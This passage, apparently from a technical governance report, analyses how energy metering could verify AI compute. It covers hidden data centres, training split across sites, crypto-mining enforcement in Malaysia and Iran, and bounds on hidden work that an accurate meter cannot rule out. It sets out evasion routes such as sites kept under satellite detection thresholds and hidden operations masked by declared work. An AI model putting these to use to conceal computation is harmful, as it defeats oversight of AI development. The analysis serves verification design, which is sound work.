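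Fuel deliveries provide another check. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, so running a 10-megawatt site for 100 days, which takes 24 gigawatt-hours, would burn about 6 million litres. That is 200 large road tankers, or two a day, which an observer at the gate could count. Pipeline gas involves no deliveries, so the verifier would need a meter on the pipe or the supplier's records, and would have to trust them.

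Batteries are a much smaller problem for an energy total. They can smooth a load, but they don't produce energy, and if they charge behind the meter, the meter records the energy they draw. Bringing in charged batteries from elsewhere would be very conspicuous, because a shipping container of batteries holds around 5 megawatt-hours and a 10-megawatt site would use about 48 of them a day.

An operator can avoid the meter more easily than it can avoid giving off heat. Burning fuel on the site adds to the heat, because a small gas turbine turns only about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. A site that generates 10 megawatts this way gives off about 30 megawatts of heat from the turbine's exhaust and the computers.

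A verifier who can't measure the heat directly can look at the cooling equipment. If the metered load is 5 megawatts and the cooling plant can remove at most 12, the site can't run more than 7 megawatts of unmetered equipment for long without overheating, unless some of the heat leaves another way. This limit is usually loose because operators install spare chillers and leave room for growth. The ratings of the transformers and cables set a similar limit, which is also usually loose.

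### The Colossus turbines

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis shows both the problem and one way it can come to light. According to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, an article by a US advocacy group, xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits while it waited for its full grid connection. The public found out because civil society groups paid for flights over the site. A separate analysis of satellite data then reported that peak pollution near the site had risen by 79%.

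ARI doesn't give the turbines' output, and their permit status is unclear because it describes them both as unpermitted and as running at double their permitted capacity. But the energy could easily be enough to matter to a compute estimate. Generating just 25 megawatts for six months would produce about 110 gigawatt-hours that the grid meter wouldn't record. That is more than the 98 gigawatt-hours that a $10^{26}$ FLOP run on H100s would take in the example given earlier.

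Outside observers could find the turbines because they already knew where Colossus was and gas turbines are large, hot and polluting. An aerial photograph can show that generators are there, and an infrared image can show which are hot at that moment, but neither shows how much electricity they produced over several months. A verifier would need meters on the generators or fuel records to determine that.

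No routine report would have filled the gap, either. ARI complains that US operators can choose which energy figures to disclose.

On-site generation may also become less suspicious. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make it normal for a large site to draw little from the grid. Utility records would then be a poor guide to how much computing a site does, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

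### How large can an undeclared site be?

All of these safeguards depend on knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates how visible undisguised sites of different sizes would be. It measures size in H100 equivalents and allows about 1 kilowatt for each. Its counts of data centres come from Pilz and Heim (2023). The last column is calculated for H100s running in BF16 at 40% of peak.

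| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Comparable loads | Time to do $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus crypto mines, smelters and paper mills | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | More data centres, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores | 290 days |
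| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above this size, plus millions of commercial customers | 8 years |

A steady 10-megawatt load stands out in a utility's records, but it could belong to a factory or a university campus. Satellite images can narrow the possibilities. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers beside it is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

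Cooling towers are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site would use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket or an office block. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit for reliable detection from space at about 10 megawatts. This estimate rests on a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and none was close to 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller sites than one researcher can with public images.

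A deliberately hidden site could be larger. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though it describes the top of that range as difficult. Baker and colleagues mention building underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. They think this would cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal the site. Vibration or sound sensors can help confirm a suspicion about a particular place, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

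States also have power sources that no civilian utility records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over several sites, though doing so would be "non-trivial".

Whether a site can be detected depends on its power and cooling, so more efficient chips make a training run of a given size harder to detect. In the earlier comparison, moving a $10^{26}$ FLOP run from H100s to Rubin GPUs in FP8 cut the site's power from 41 megawatts to 8.3 or less, which is below the 10-megawatt threshold.

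### Training spread over several sites

Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. A single site with all the chips would draw about 120 megawatts and probably be easy to find. Each of the 20 sites would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 US homes.

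Splitting a run makes it less efficient, since the sites have to exchange model updates over slower connections and some chips may have to wait. Scher and Thiergart don't estimate this loss, but they argue that a state determined to break an agreement would accept even a 30% increase in cost. If the state made up for the lost efficiency with 30% more chips, each site would draw 7.8 megawatts, still below the level at which satellite images seem to work reliably.

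More sites do give the verifier more chances to find one. If each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is 64%. With a 1% chance each, it is 18%. Independence is questionable, because the same design or disguise may work or fail at every site. Finding one site also wouldn't reveal the size of the whole run. An inspector would have found 5,000 chips, which might be too few to break the rules on their own.

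National electricity statistics would not reveal the 20 sites. Together the sites would draw 120 megawatts, about 0.6% of the average power that US data centres used in 2023 according to the Lawrence Berkeley estimate, and the error in that estimate is almost certainly larger than 0.6%.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for data centres by their electricity use. Only a few companies can make such chips, and more than 80% of the power that data centres used in 2024 went to non-AI work, so a search by power would mostly turn up irrelevant buildings. Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had located the data centres for only 15% of the total, though it looked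 only for the largest ones.

Owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips could probably be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. At 1.2 kilowatts each, a million H100s would need 1.2 gigawatts, far too much to hide in one building. If they were spread over 200 sites, each site would draw 6 megawatts.

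## How well does power use reveal illicit cryptocurrency mining?

Illegal cryptocurrency miners already spread large amounts of hidden computing over many small sites, and utilities and police have spent years looking for them. Some miners steal electricity, usually by wiring their machines to the supply ahead of the meter. Others pay for their electricity but mine despite a government ban or without a required licence. A third group secretly runs mining software on someone else's computers, which security researchers call cryptojacking.

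### What a utility can see

Mining machines draw nearly constant power day and night, while a household's use rises and falls. Engineers measure this steadiness by load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A house that averages 1 kilowatt and peaks at 5 has a load factor of 0.2. According to WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*, the illegal mines that officials found in Tehran province held about 14 machines each, and each machine drew 2.3 kilowatts. Adding one such mine's constant 32 kilowatts to the house's use would raise its load factor to about 0.9.

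This only helps if the power passes through the customer's meter. To find miners who bypass it, a utility can put another meter on the transformer that supplies the street:

$$\text{unexplained power} = \text{transformer reading} - \text{sum of customer meters} - \text{expected cable losses}$$

If a transformer serves 100 homes that average 1 kilowatt each, an unmetered 32-kilowatt mine makes the transformer's reading about a third higher than the total from the customers' meters. At a substation supplying 10 megawatts, the same mine would add only 0.3%, which is within the error of many meters. A verifier who compares panel and rack meters in a data centre uses the same method and also has to measure close to the load.

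The gap between the power supplied to a street and the total recorded by its meters doesn't show which house is using the missing power. In *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for customers whose readings rise and fall with the gap. If someone has altered a meter to record only a fraction $a$ of the true use $x(t)$, the missing power is $(1-a)\,x(t)$, which moves in step with the recorded $a\,x(t)$. They also look for customers whose daily pattern is unlike everyone else's. A miner who draws constant power from a line that bypasses the meter could escape both checks, because the resulting gap doesn't vary with anyone's readings and the miner's meter shows only ordinary household use. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Irish household data, in which they had to simulate the thefts.

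Detectors of abnormal household consumption can help a utility decide where to inspect, but their flags don't prove theft. *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks* (2025) lists detectors with scores from 94% to 99.6%, but honest customers greatly outnumber thieves. Peninsular Malaysia has 5.56 million smart meters, and the authorities found 1,900 theft cases among their users in 2025. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest customers there would produce about 22,000 false alarms. Even if it caught every one of those thieves, more than 90% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

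Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), narrows the search further by looking for heat. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, teams fly thermal drones at night over streets with unexplained power losses, then walk those streets with handheld load sensors. A 32-kilowatt mine gives off as much heat as about 20 portable heaters. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) reports that miners have adapted, some by installing heat shields and others by playing nature sounds to cover the noise of their machines.

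### What the campaigns found

Mining is legal in Malaysia if operators obtain power properly and pay taxes, so the authorities mainly pursue theft. The national electricity utility, TNB, found power theft at 14,489 premises between 2020 and 2025 and lost RM5.14 billion (about $1.2 billion) to theft mostly linked to mining, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025).

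Iran licenses miners, but Fortune (2021) reported that 85% of mining there was unlicensed, in places from homes to mosques. By February 2025 the national power company, Tavanir, had confiscated more than 240,000 machines that together drew about 800 megawatts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025).

Most of these mines were small. The table combines WANA's figures for Tehran with counts from *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) and Iran International. The last column is calculated as if every machine drew the average power of those in Tehran.

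| Campaign | Sites or raids | Machines | Machines per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 | 75,578 | 25 | 57 kW |
| Johor state, January 2025 to June 2026 | 16 | 158 | 10 | 23 kW |
| Johor state, two days in July 2026 | 4 | 71 | 18 | 41 kW |
| Tehran province | 104 | 1,465 | 14 | 32 kW |
| Alborz province, March to June 2025 | 26 | 168 | 6 | 15 kW |

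There are exceptions, such as a site where Iranian police seized 7,000 machines, the country's largest haul at the time, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*. If all the machines were running at 2.3 kilowatts, the site drew about 16 megawatts. These are only the mines that people found, and undiscovered ones could be smaller, or larger and better hidden.

Nobody seems to know how much mining the Iranian authorities have missed. WANA reports 427,000 active machines drawing more than 1,400 megawatts. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر* puts the illegal load at over 2,000 megawatts. bne IntelliNews reports an estimate that three times as many machines remained active as Tavanir had seized, which implies about 2,400 megawatts. These figures equal 2% to 3.4% of Iran's record demand of about 70,000 megawatts, which is small enough to be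 hard to distinguish from other changes in demand. Kayhan also reports that demand between 1 and 6 a.m. grew by more than 10%, and that officials blame much of this on hidden mining. But night-time demand is probably much higher than 20,000 megawatts, so 2,000 megawatts of mining would be less than 10% of it and is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Finding an illicit mine doesn't necessarily stop its operators. The 14,489 premises TNB identified led to only 77 investigation papers. Operators move between empty shops and houses, and in 85 cases the person named on the account was a victim of identity misuse. In Iran, members of parliament were still amending the law against unlicensed mining in December 2026, according to the Russian news agency Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

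China's experience was similar. It had 69% of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020 and banned the industry in 2021. The Cambridge centre's mining map put China's share at zero that July and at about a fifth by January 2022. That evidence came from the internet addresses of miners connecting to pools, not from electricity data.

### Meters or tips?

The Malaysian and Iranian totals don't separate the mines that power data revealed from those that neighbours reported. The best indirect evidence is in Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026). Power theft cases among smart-meter users rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister credited the rise to better detection by smart meters and transformer meters.

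Those cases cover all kinds of theft, though, and they cost RM41 million in total over the five years, less than 1% of TNB's RM5.14 billion. Smart meters may have detected some thefts before the losses grew, but they seem unlikely to have revealed most of the large mines.

Individual cases show a mixture of methods:

- In Johor, police and TNB gathered intelligence on the 71 machines and raided them after about a month of operation.
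- Miners moved into ElementX Mall, a largely empty shopping centre in Malaysia, in early 2022. They had gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of the machines went viral. (The Star doesn't say whether they were stealing power.)
- In one Iranian case, voltage drops led local people to complain.
- Iranian fire departments have reported several fires linked to mining machines.
- Power company staff in Alborz stopped a vehicle that was carrying 26 machines.

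Iran relies heavily on informers to find illegal mines. An official told Iran International that identifying them was "challenging", especially in large industrial areas, and that public cooperation had been crucial. Kayhan reports that the maximum reward for reporting a site has risen from 200 million to 300 million tomans. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that the authorities were still advertising rewards in June 2026.

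Tips seem to matter less for ordinary theft. Free Press Journal's *MP West Discom Detects Over 41,000 Power Theft And Irregularity Cases* describes an Indian utility that inspected more than 98,000 places between January and November 2026, partly because of technical reports and alerts, and found theft or irregularities at over 41,000 of them. The public sent 520 complaints through the utility's app in five months, or about 100 a month, compared with roughly 3,700 cases a month from all sources.

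### Mining on other people's computers

Cryptojacking barely changes what a utility sees, because the computers are already there and their owner pays the bill. It also produces little network traffic. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes dozens of attempts to use computers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine. It notes that the mining is hard to detect because almost all of it happens inside the affected machine.

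Researchers have therefore looked for signs of mining in the processor. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) used hardware performance counters, which tally events such as completed instructions and failed memory lookups. Mining repeats one algorithm, so it produces a recognisable mix of these events. Classifiers trained on that mix reportedly achieved near-perfect results from samples as short as five seconds on two types of processor. Because software on the machine reads the counters, the method suits an owner trying to catch an intruder but not a verifier who distrusts the owner.

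A sensor outside the computer avoids that problem. MagTracer, which Rui Xiao and colleagues presented in 2023, detects cryptojacking from a GPU's magnetic field. Gargiulo and Kulp cite it as a precedent for their own magnetic probe.

### The price of disguise

Cryptojackers can try to avoid detection by mining less intensively. Rahman and Tajdari note that Gangwal and colleagues predicted this would work in some cases but reduce the miner's profit. Arithmetic supports the prediction about profit, since a machine that mines half the time earns half as much.

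Miners can pay for their electricity or steal it and risk a raid. Police estimated that the Johor group made RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month, while TNB valued the stolen electricity at about RM67,500. Paying for it would have left the group with RM12,500 to RM32,500. Imitating a household's daily pattern of electricity use would also have been expensive, because the group owed RM20,000 to RM24,000 a month in rent for the four premises however long the machines ran. Some miners may accept that cost. Kayhan reports that hidden mining in Iran happens mostly at off-peak hours, although WANA describes the machines as running around the clock.

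Disguising AI training also slows it down. When Gargiulo and Kulp altered training on one GPU to look like inference, it ran 28% to 69% slower. But a state that wants a particular model might accept the slowdown, whereas a miner stops when mining is no longer profitable.

### Would the same methods find undeclared training?

The survival of illegal mining is weak evidence that a state could hide frontier training, because training needs a much larger site. In the earlier example, a $10^{26}$ FLOP run on H100s would draw about 41 megawatts, roughly 700 times as much as the average mine in Malaysia's raids. It would also need about $870 million worth of chips, which would be hard to move from one site to another.

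Miners can also split their work across sites much more easily than AI developers can, because mining machines, unlike training chips, exchange very little data. A thousand houses can do the work of one large mine. An average illegal mine in Tehran uses enough power to run about 27 H100s, which would take around 30 years to do $10^{25}$ operations. To finish sooner, a developer would have to coordinate a very large number of such sites over ordinary internet connections.

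The 7,000-machine mine in Iran may have drawn more power than three of the four versions of the $10^{26}$ FLOP run on Rubin GPUs would. The 1,400 megawatts in WANA's estimate could power more than a million H100s, so a country's authorities can lose track of a very large amount of power use when it is spread over many places.

Some of the evidence used to find illicit miners would also be missing at an AI site. A transformer supplies more power than its customers' meters record only when somebody takes power without paying, so an undeclared data centre with an ordinary account and an accurate meter would show no such difference. A constant load of 32 kilowatts is strange in a house, but a constant 10 megawatts is normal for a legal data centre. Iranian officials already find it hard to pick out mines among large industrial customers. Even Iran's licensed mines averaged about 4 megawatts each,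 based on Fortune's figures.

Losing hundreds of millions of ringgit a year also gave TNB a strong reason to search, which a utility doesn't have when the customer pays the bill.

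## How much hidden computation can a correct meter miss?

An operator could run undeclared work on chips the verifier already knows about, alongside its declared jobs, without needing a secret building or a cable that bypasses the meter. An accurate meter would record the extra energy, but the verifier would still have to decide whether the declared work alone could account for the total.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could pass that check. They assume a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with, and separate checks confirming that all the declared work ran in the numeric format the operator stated.

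The calculation would fail if the operator declared work it never ran, because the energy set aside for that work could power hidden work instead. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate submissions, asking for intermediate results and checking the code for calculations that serve no purpose. They expect the code check to be the hardest.

### Why one energy total fits many workloads

Suppose an A100 uses 1,000 joules on 16-bit matrix multiplications. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation for this work, depending mainly on the values in the matrices. The chip could therefore have done between 460 trillion and 910 trillion operations. If the verifier doesn't know the number format either, the range is about 50 trillion to 1,270 trillion.

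Recording the power from moment to moment doesn't narrow this range by itself, because the operator influences the energy per operation throughout the period. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily, so Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier who modelled those constraints could probably learn more from a detailed record, but they haven't worked out how much more.

Baker and colleagues describe the verifier as having a "menu of options" for each chip. A meter reading might fit one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was doing inference. The operator would pick an option and support it by producing the results of that work.

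Picking options separately for each machine leaves a loophole. Suppose one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator who ran B on the first server and A on the second would have done 400 operations, but could show the verifier only 100 of each job and hide the other 200. The verifier could close this loophole by rejecting any account in which swapping the jobs between servers would have produced more of both.

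### Two limits on hidden work

Unexplained energy limits how much hidden work a chip can do, and so does free time on the chip. Kimpson and colleagues calculate both limits for one chip over a fixed period of length $T$, using these quantities:

- $C_{\max}$ is the number of operations the chip could do in the period at its published peak speed in the declared format.
- $h$ is the declared utilisation, meaning the declared operations divided by $C_{\max}$.
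- $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the most and the least energy that each declared operation could have used on average.
- $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the least energy that each hidden operation could add.
- $\Delta E_0$ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead energy that the verifier has to allow for.
- $\gamma$ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's format divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

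The energy limit follows in four steps:

1. The operator declared $h\,C_{\max}$ operations. Honest work could have used as much as $r_{\text{hi}}\,h\,C_{\max}$ joules, plus the highest overhead. The verifier can raise an alarm only above that level, or it would sometimes accuse an honest operator.
2. The declared work might really have used only $r_{\text{lo}}\,h\,C_{\max}$ joules, plus the lowest overhead.
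3. The difference, $(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,h\,C_{\max} + \Delta E_0$, is energy that could have powered hidden work without raising the alarm.
4. Dividing by $r_{\text{cov}}$ gives the largest number of hidden operations that this energy could pay for.

As a share of $C_{\max}$, the energy limit is

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}}$$

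The time limit is simpler. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up $hT$ of the period, which leaves $(1-h)T$ for anything else. Hidden work in a faster format can do $\gamma$ times as many operations in that time as declared work could, so

$$\beta_{\text{time}} = (1-h)\,\gamma$$

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound $\beta$ is the smaller of the two.

A lower alarm threshold would reduce the unexplained energy, but it would also flag honest operators, because work on ordinary data is probably close to $r_{\text{hi}}$.

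### The bound for one A100

For declared 16-bit work, Kimpson and colleagues use 1.10 pJ for $r_{\text{lo}}$ and 2.19 pJ for $r_{\text{hi}}$. They use 0.51 pJ for $r_{\text{cov}}$, a cautious estimate of the energy an 8-bit multiplication of zeros adds to the total. The overhead uncertainty is 41.2 watts, which covers the chip's different idle states and a 5% sensor error. $\gamma$ is 2 because the A100's INT8 peak is twice its 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

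Over ten seconds at a declared utilisation of 42%, the calculation is:

1. The chip's capacity is $3.12 \times 10^{15}$ operations, and the declared work is 42% of that, or $1.31 \times 10^{15}$.
2. The verifier can't tell whether each declared operation used 1.10 or 2.19 pJ, which leaves about 1,430 joules unexplained.
3. Ten seconds of uncertain overhead adds 412 joules.
4. At 0.51 pJ each, those 1,840 joules would pay for $3.6 \times 10^{15}$ hidden operations.
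5. The chip has 5.8 seconds free. At the INT8 peak, that is also enough for $3.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations.

Both limits come to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The table shows the limits at other levels of declared work.

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
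| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The bound rises with declared work up to 42%, because more declared work means more energy that the verifier can't determine precisely. Beyond 42% it falls, because the declared work leaves less time for hidden computation.

The share can exceed one because $C_{\max}$ counts operations at the speed of the declared format, and hidden INT8 work can do that many operations in half the period. If the verifier knew that any hidden work also used a 16-bit format, the share couldn't exceed one, and Kimpson and colleagues put the worst case at 0.66.

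The first row is relevant to a verifier checking that chips are idle. Even if overhead were the only source of uncertainty, a chip could perform operations at 26% of its 16-bit peak rate undetected, if they used as little energy as multiplying zeros. Switching the chips off removes this uncertainty.

Real training often runs at a third to a half of the 16-bit peak, close to the utilisation at which the most computation could be hidden. But a chip at 42% utilisation may be waiting for data, or running its declared program more slowly than the published peak, so it isn't necessarily free for the other 58% of the time. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues reached in their tests, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91.

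The worst case also requires a reading right at the alarm threshold. Over the same ten seconds, every 100 joules below the threshold lowers the energy limit by about 0.06.

### How much did real runs hide?

The formula combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, but a real run may not be able to achieve all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore compared runs without hidden work on another A100 with runs that contained hidden work but used a similar amount of energy. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's declared-format capacity, and it passed with less than 1% to spare.

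That run had a declared utilisation of 21.6%, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.72. Part of the gap arises because the run didn't reach the extreme energy values in the formula. The declared and hidden work also took longer than they would have at the published peak speeds, and above about 24% declared utilisation the period was too short for both.

Based on these measurements, the most that a meter and a format check could miss is between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is for test arithmetic that used only 0.54 pJ per operation, so it doesn't show that a developer could hide that much useful training.

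### What further checks would add

Kimpson and colleagues then recalculate the worst case as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column multiplies the one-chip result by the capacity of 10,000 A100s over a year, $9.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This column is only a rough guide, because the paper has no bound for a whole cluster.

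| Added condition | Worst case | Hidden operations, 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| The declared format is correct | 1.16 | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed and data location | 0.34 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the tested transformer blocks | 0.071 | $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| The chip never returns to its coldest idle state | 0.059 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ |

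Only the last two rows fall below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and with 20,000 chips all four would be above it.

#### Re-running the declared work

The verifier can measure how much energy the declared work needs by repeating it on its own chips. It then has to allow only for the difference between its chips and the operator's, rather than for the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, based on the small differences between the A100s they tested. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, their example for chips from different makers, the worst case would rise from 0.34 to 0.54.

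Larger tests suggest that a few A100s may not be representative. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) tested five clusters, including the Summit supercomputer, which has 27,648 V100s. The speed of supposedly identical GPUs in the same cluster varied by 8% on average, and some took 1.5 times as long as the median chip.

If energy per operation also varied by 8%, the difference could be nearly 0.18 pJ and the worst case about 0.5. Random variation would mostly average out over a large cluster, but the operator chooses which chips do the declared work. Sinha and colleagues tested chips older than the A100 and measured speed rather than energy per operation.

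If the verifier didn't know the clock speed, it couldn't work out the voltage and would have to allow for the whole 1.5-fold range in energy that Kimpson and colleagues assume. Even with perfectly matched chips, the worst case would then stay at about 1, so re-running the work would add almost nothing to the format check.

They mention three possible ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the verifier can trust, the facility could lock the clock, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the radio waves that circuits emit at the clock frequency. The verifier could then look up the voltage in the chip's list of clock speeds and voltages. None of the three is ready to deploy, so the condition in the table is hypothetical for now, and the two rows below it depend on that condition.

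The verifier also has to know where the chip kept its data, although this made little difference in the matrix tests.

#### Restricting the hidden work

Multiplying zeros produces nothing useful, so 0.51 pJ per operation is probably too low for work that anyone would want to hide. Kimpson and colleagues instead use their measurements of the Pythia layer, a transformer block (the repeating unit of a language model). The layer's lower-energy configuration added at least 2.53 pJ per operation, after allowing for measurement error. At that rate, an unexplained joule could power only a fifth as many hidden operations, and the worst case falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

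This is an assumption about the operator that the verifier can't check from the meter. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work takes this much energy. If better software halved the energy per operation, the worst case would double to 0.14.

Even without re-running the declared work, a verifier could use the same assumption to lower the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40 by putting 2.53 pJ into the original formula. This would require no new way of reading the clock, provided that the chip stayed near the clock speeds in the tests.

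If the verifier instead assumes only that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format, the result is 0.23 with the re-run included. Kimpson and colleagues argue that INT8 isn't a viable format for training a frontier model from scratch. That seems reasonable for the A100, but newer chips support FP8, and Meta and DeepSeek have already trained large models in that format.

#### Fixing the overhead range

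The original overhead range includes a chip that hasn't yet loaded any program. A chip that is working throughout the period can't be in that state. Excluding that state narrows the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the worst case from 0.071 to 0.059.

Overhead accounts for about 0.040 of the remaining 0.059. If a trusted instrument on the site measured it directly, leaving only the sensor error, the worst case would fall to 0.030. Without the other checks, narrowing the overhead range lowers the original 1.16 only to 1.12.

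### How far do the A100 figures apply?

The voltage is again the least certain part of the result. Operators can choose among 80 clock settings on this version of the A100, from 210 to 1,410 MHz, according to *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026). The cluster that Kimpson and colleagues used kept the clock between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz during their main measurements, at the top of that range. The chip may be more efficient at lower settings. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* found that an A100 running molecular simulations used the least energy at 990 MHz.

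*Joule is FLOP* (2026), which models energy use on NVIDIA's B200, reports that voltage on modern GPUs barely changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the maximum. If the A100 behaves the same way, slowing it down from the tested speeds would lower the voltage at first and then have little further effect. Nearly all of the voltage range missing from the tests would then be at lower voltages, where each operation uses less energy.

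Running the chip at a slower clock could raise the worst case above 1.16. If it cut the energy used by the lowest-energy declared and hidden operations to two-thirds of the measured values, the formula would give about 1.49. That figure is too high because a slower clock also reduces the chip's capacity, but 1.16 isn't a firm maximum if the operator controls the clock.

Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, whereas a real verifier would use an outside meter. NVIDIA hasn't published an accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so they used the 5% error that NVIDIA documents for much older chips.

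An outside meter would also measure conversion losses and other equipment, which would widen the overhead range. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested, the power used by everything except the two GPUs varied by about 110 watts, or 55 watts per GPU. Adding this uncertainty would raise the original worst case only from 1.16 to 1.33 but would more than double the lowest figure, from 0.059 to 0.13.

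All the measurements come from one chip model, and newer chips could give very different results. Rubin, for example, has a much higher FP4 peak. If its declared utilisation were 42% and time were the only limit, it could do hidden FP4 work equal to about five times its BF16 capacity. The energy limit would probably be lower, but no one has published the measurements needed to calculate it.

The bound is even harder to calculate for a whole facility, because it depends on how the operator spreads the declared work over thousands of chips and which formats each chip uses. Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for many chips as an open question.

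### Relative and absolute bounds

The bound $\beta$ is relative because it limits how much computation the chip could have done beyond the amount in a declaration that the verifier trusts. An absolute bound does not depend on the declaration and limits all the computation on the site, usually by multiplying the energy by the highest number of operations per joule that the operator could have achieved.

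10,000 A100s drawing their rated 400 watts all year use 35 GWh of electricity. The table shows how the maximum number of operations, declared and hidden together, depends on what the verifier knows.

| Basis for the limit | Maximum operations in a year |
|---|---|
| The chips are A100s, and the verifier trusts a declaration at 42% utilisation | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ |
| The chips are A100s, with no declaration | $2.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
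| The chips may match Rubin's FP4 datasheet ratio | $2.4 \times 10^{27}$ |
| The chips may reach the estimated limit of CMOS technology | $5.9 \times 10^{29}$ |

The second row is the A100's peak INT8 throughput multiplied by a full year. A trusted declaration lowers this figure by only about a fifth in the worst case, and knowing which chips are in the building matters much more.

The last row uses an estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They estimated that the least energy needed to switch a transistor reliably is between $3 \times 10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ joules, and that 30 to 3,000 transistors must switch for each 4-bit operation. Multiplying the two gives the energy per operation for the arithmetic circuits, with a range of more than a thousandfold. After adding the energy used by wires and leakage, their central estimate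 was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule, about 240 times Rubin's FP4 ratio.

At that efficiency, a run at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would take about 590 kWh, less than even a small office uses in a year. This ceiling, like Landauer's limit, is too loose to help a verifier. At Rubin's FP4 ratio, the same run would take about 143 MWh, so a verifier could rule it out at any site that used less, if the operator had no more efficient chips.

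That kind of ceiling works best for small sites. A 35 GWh site is far above it, so the verifier has to rely on the declaration and on the further checks that reduce $\beta$. But $\beta$ is a share of the site's capacity, so the same $\beta$ allows more hidden work as the operator adds chips.

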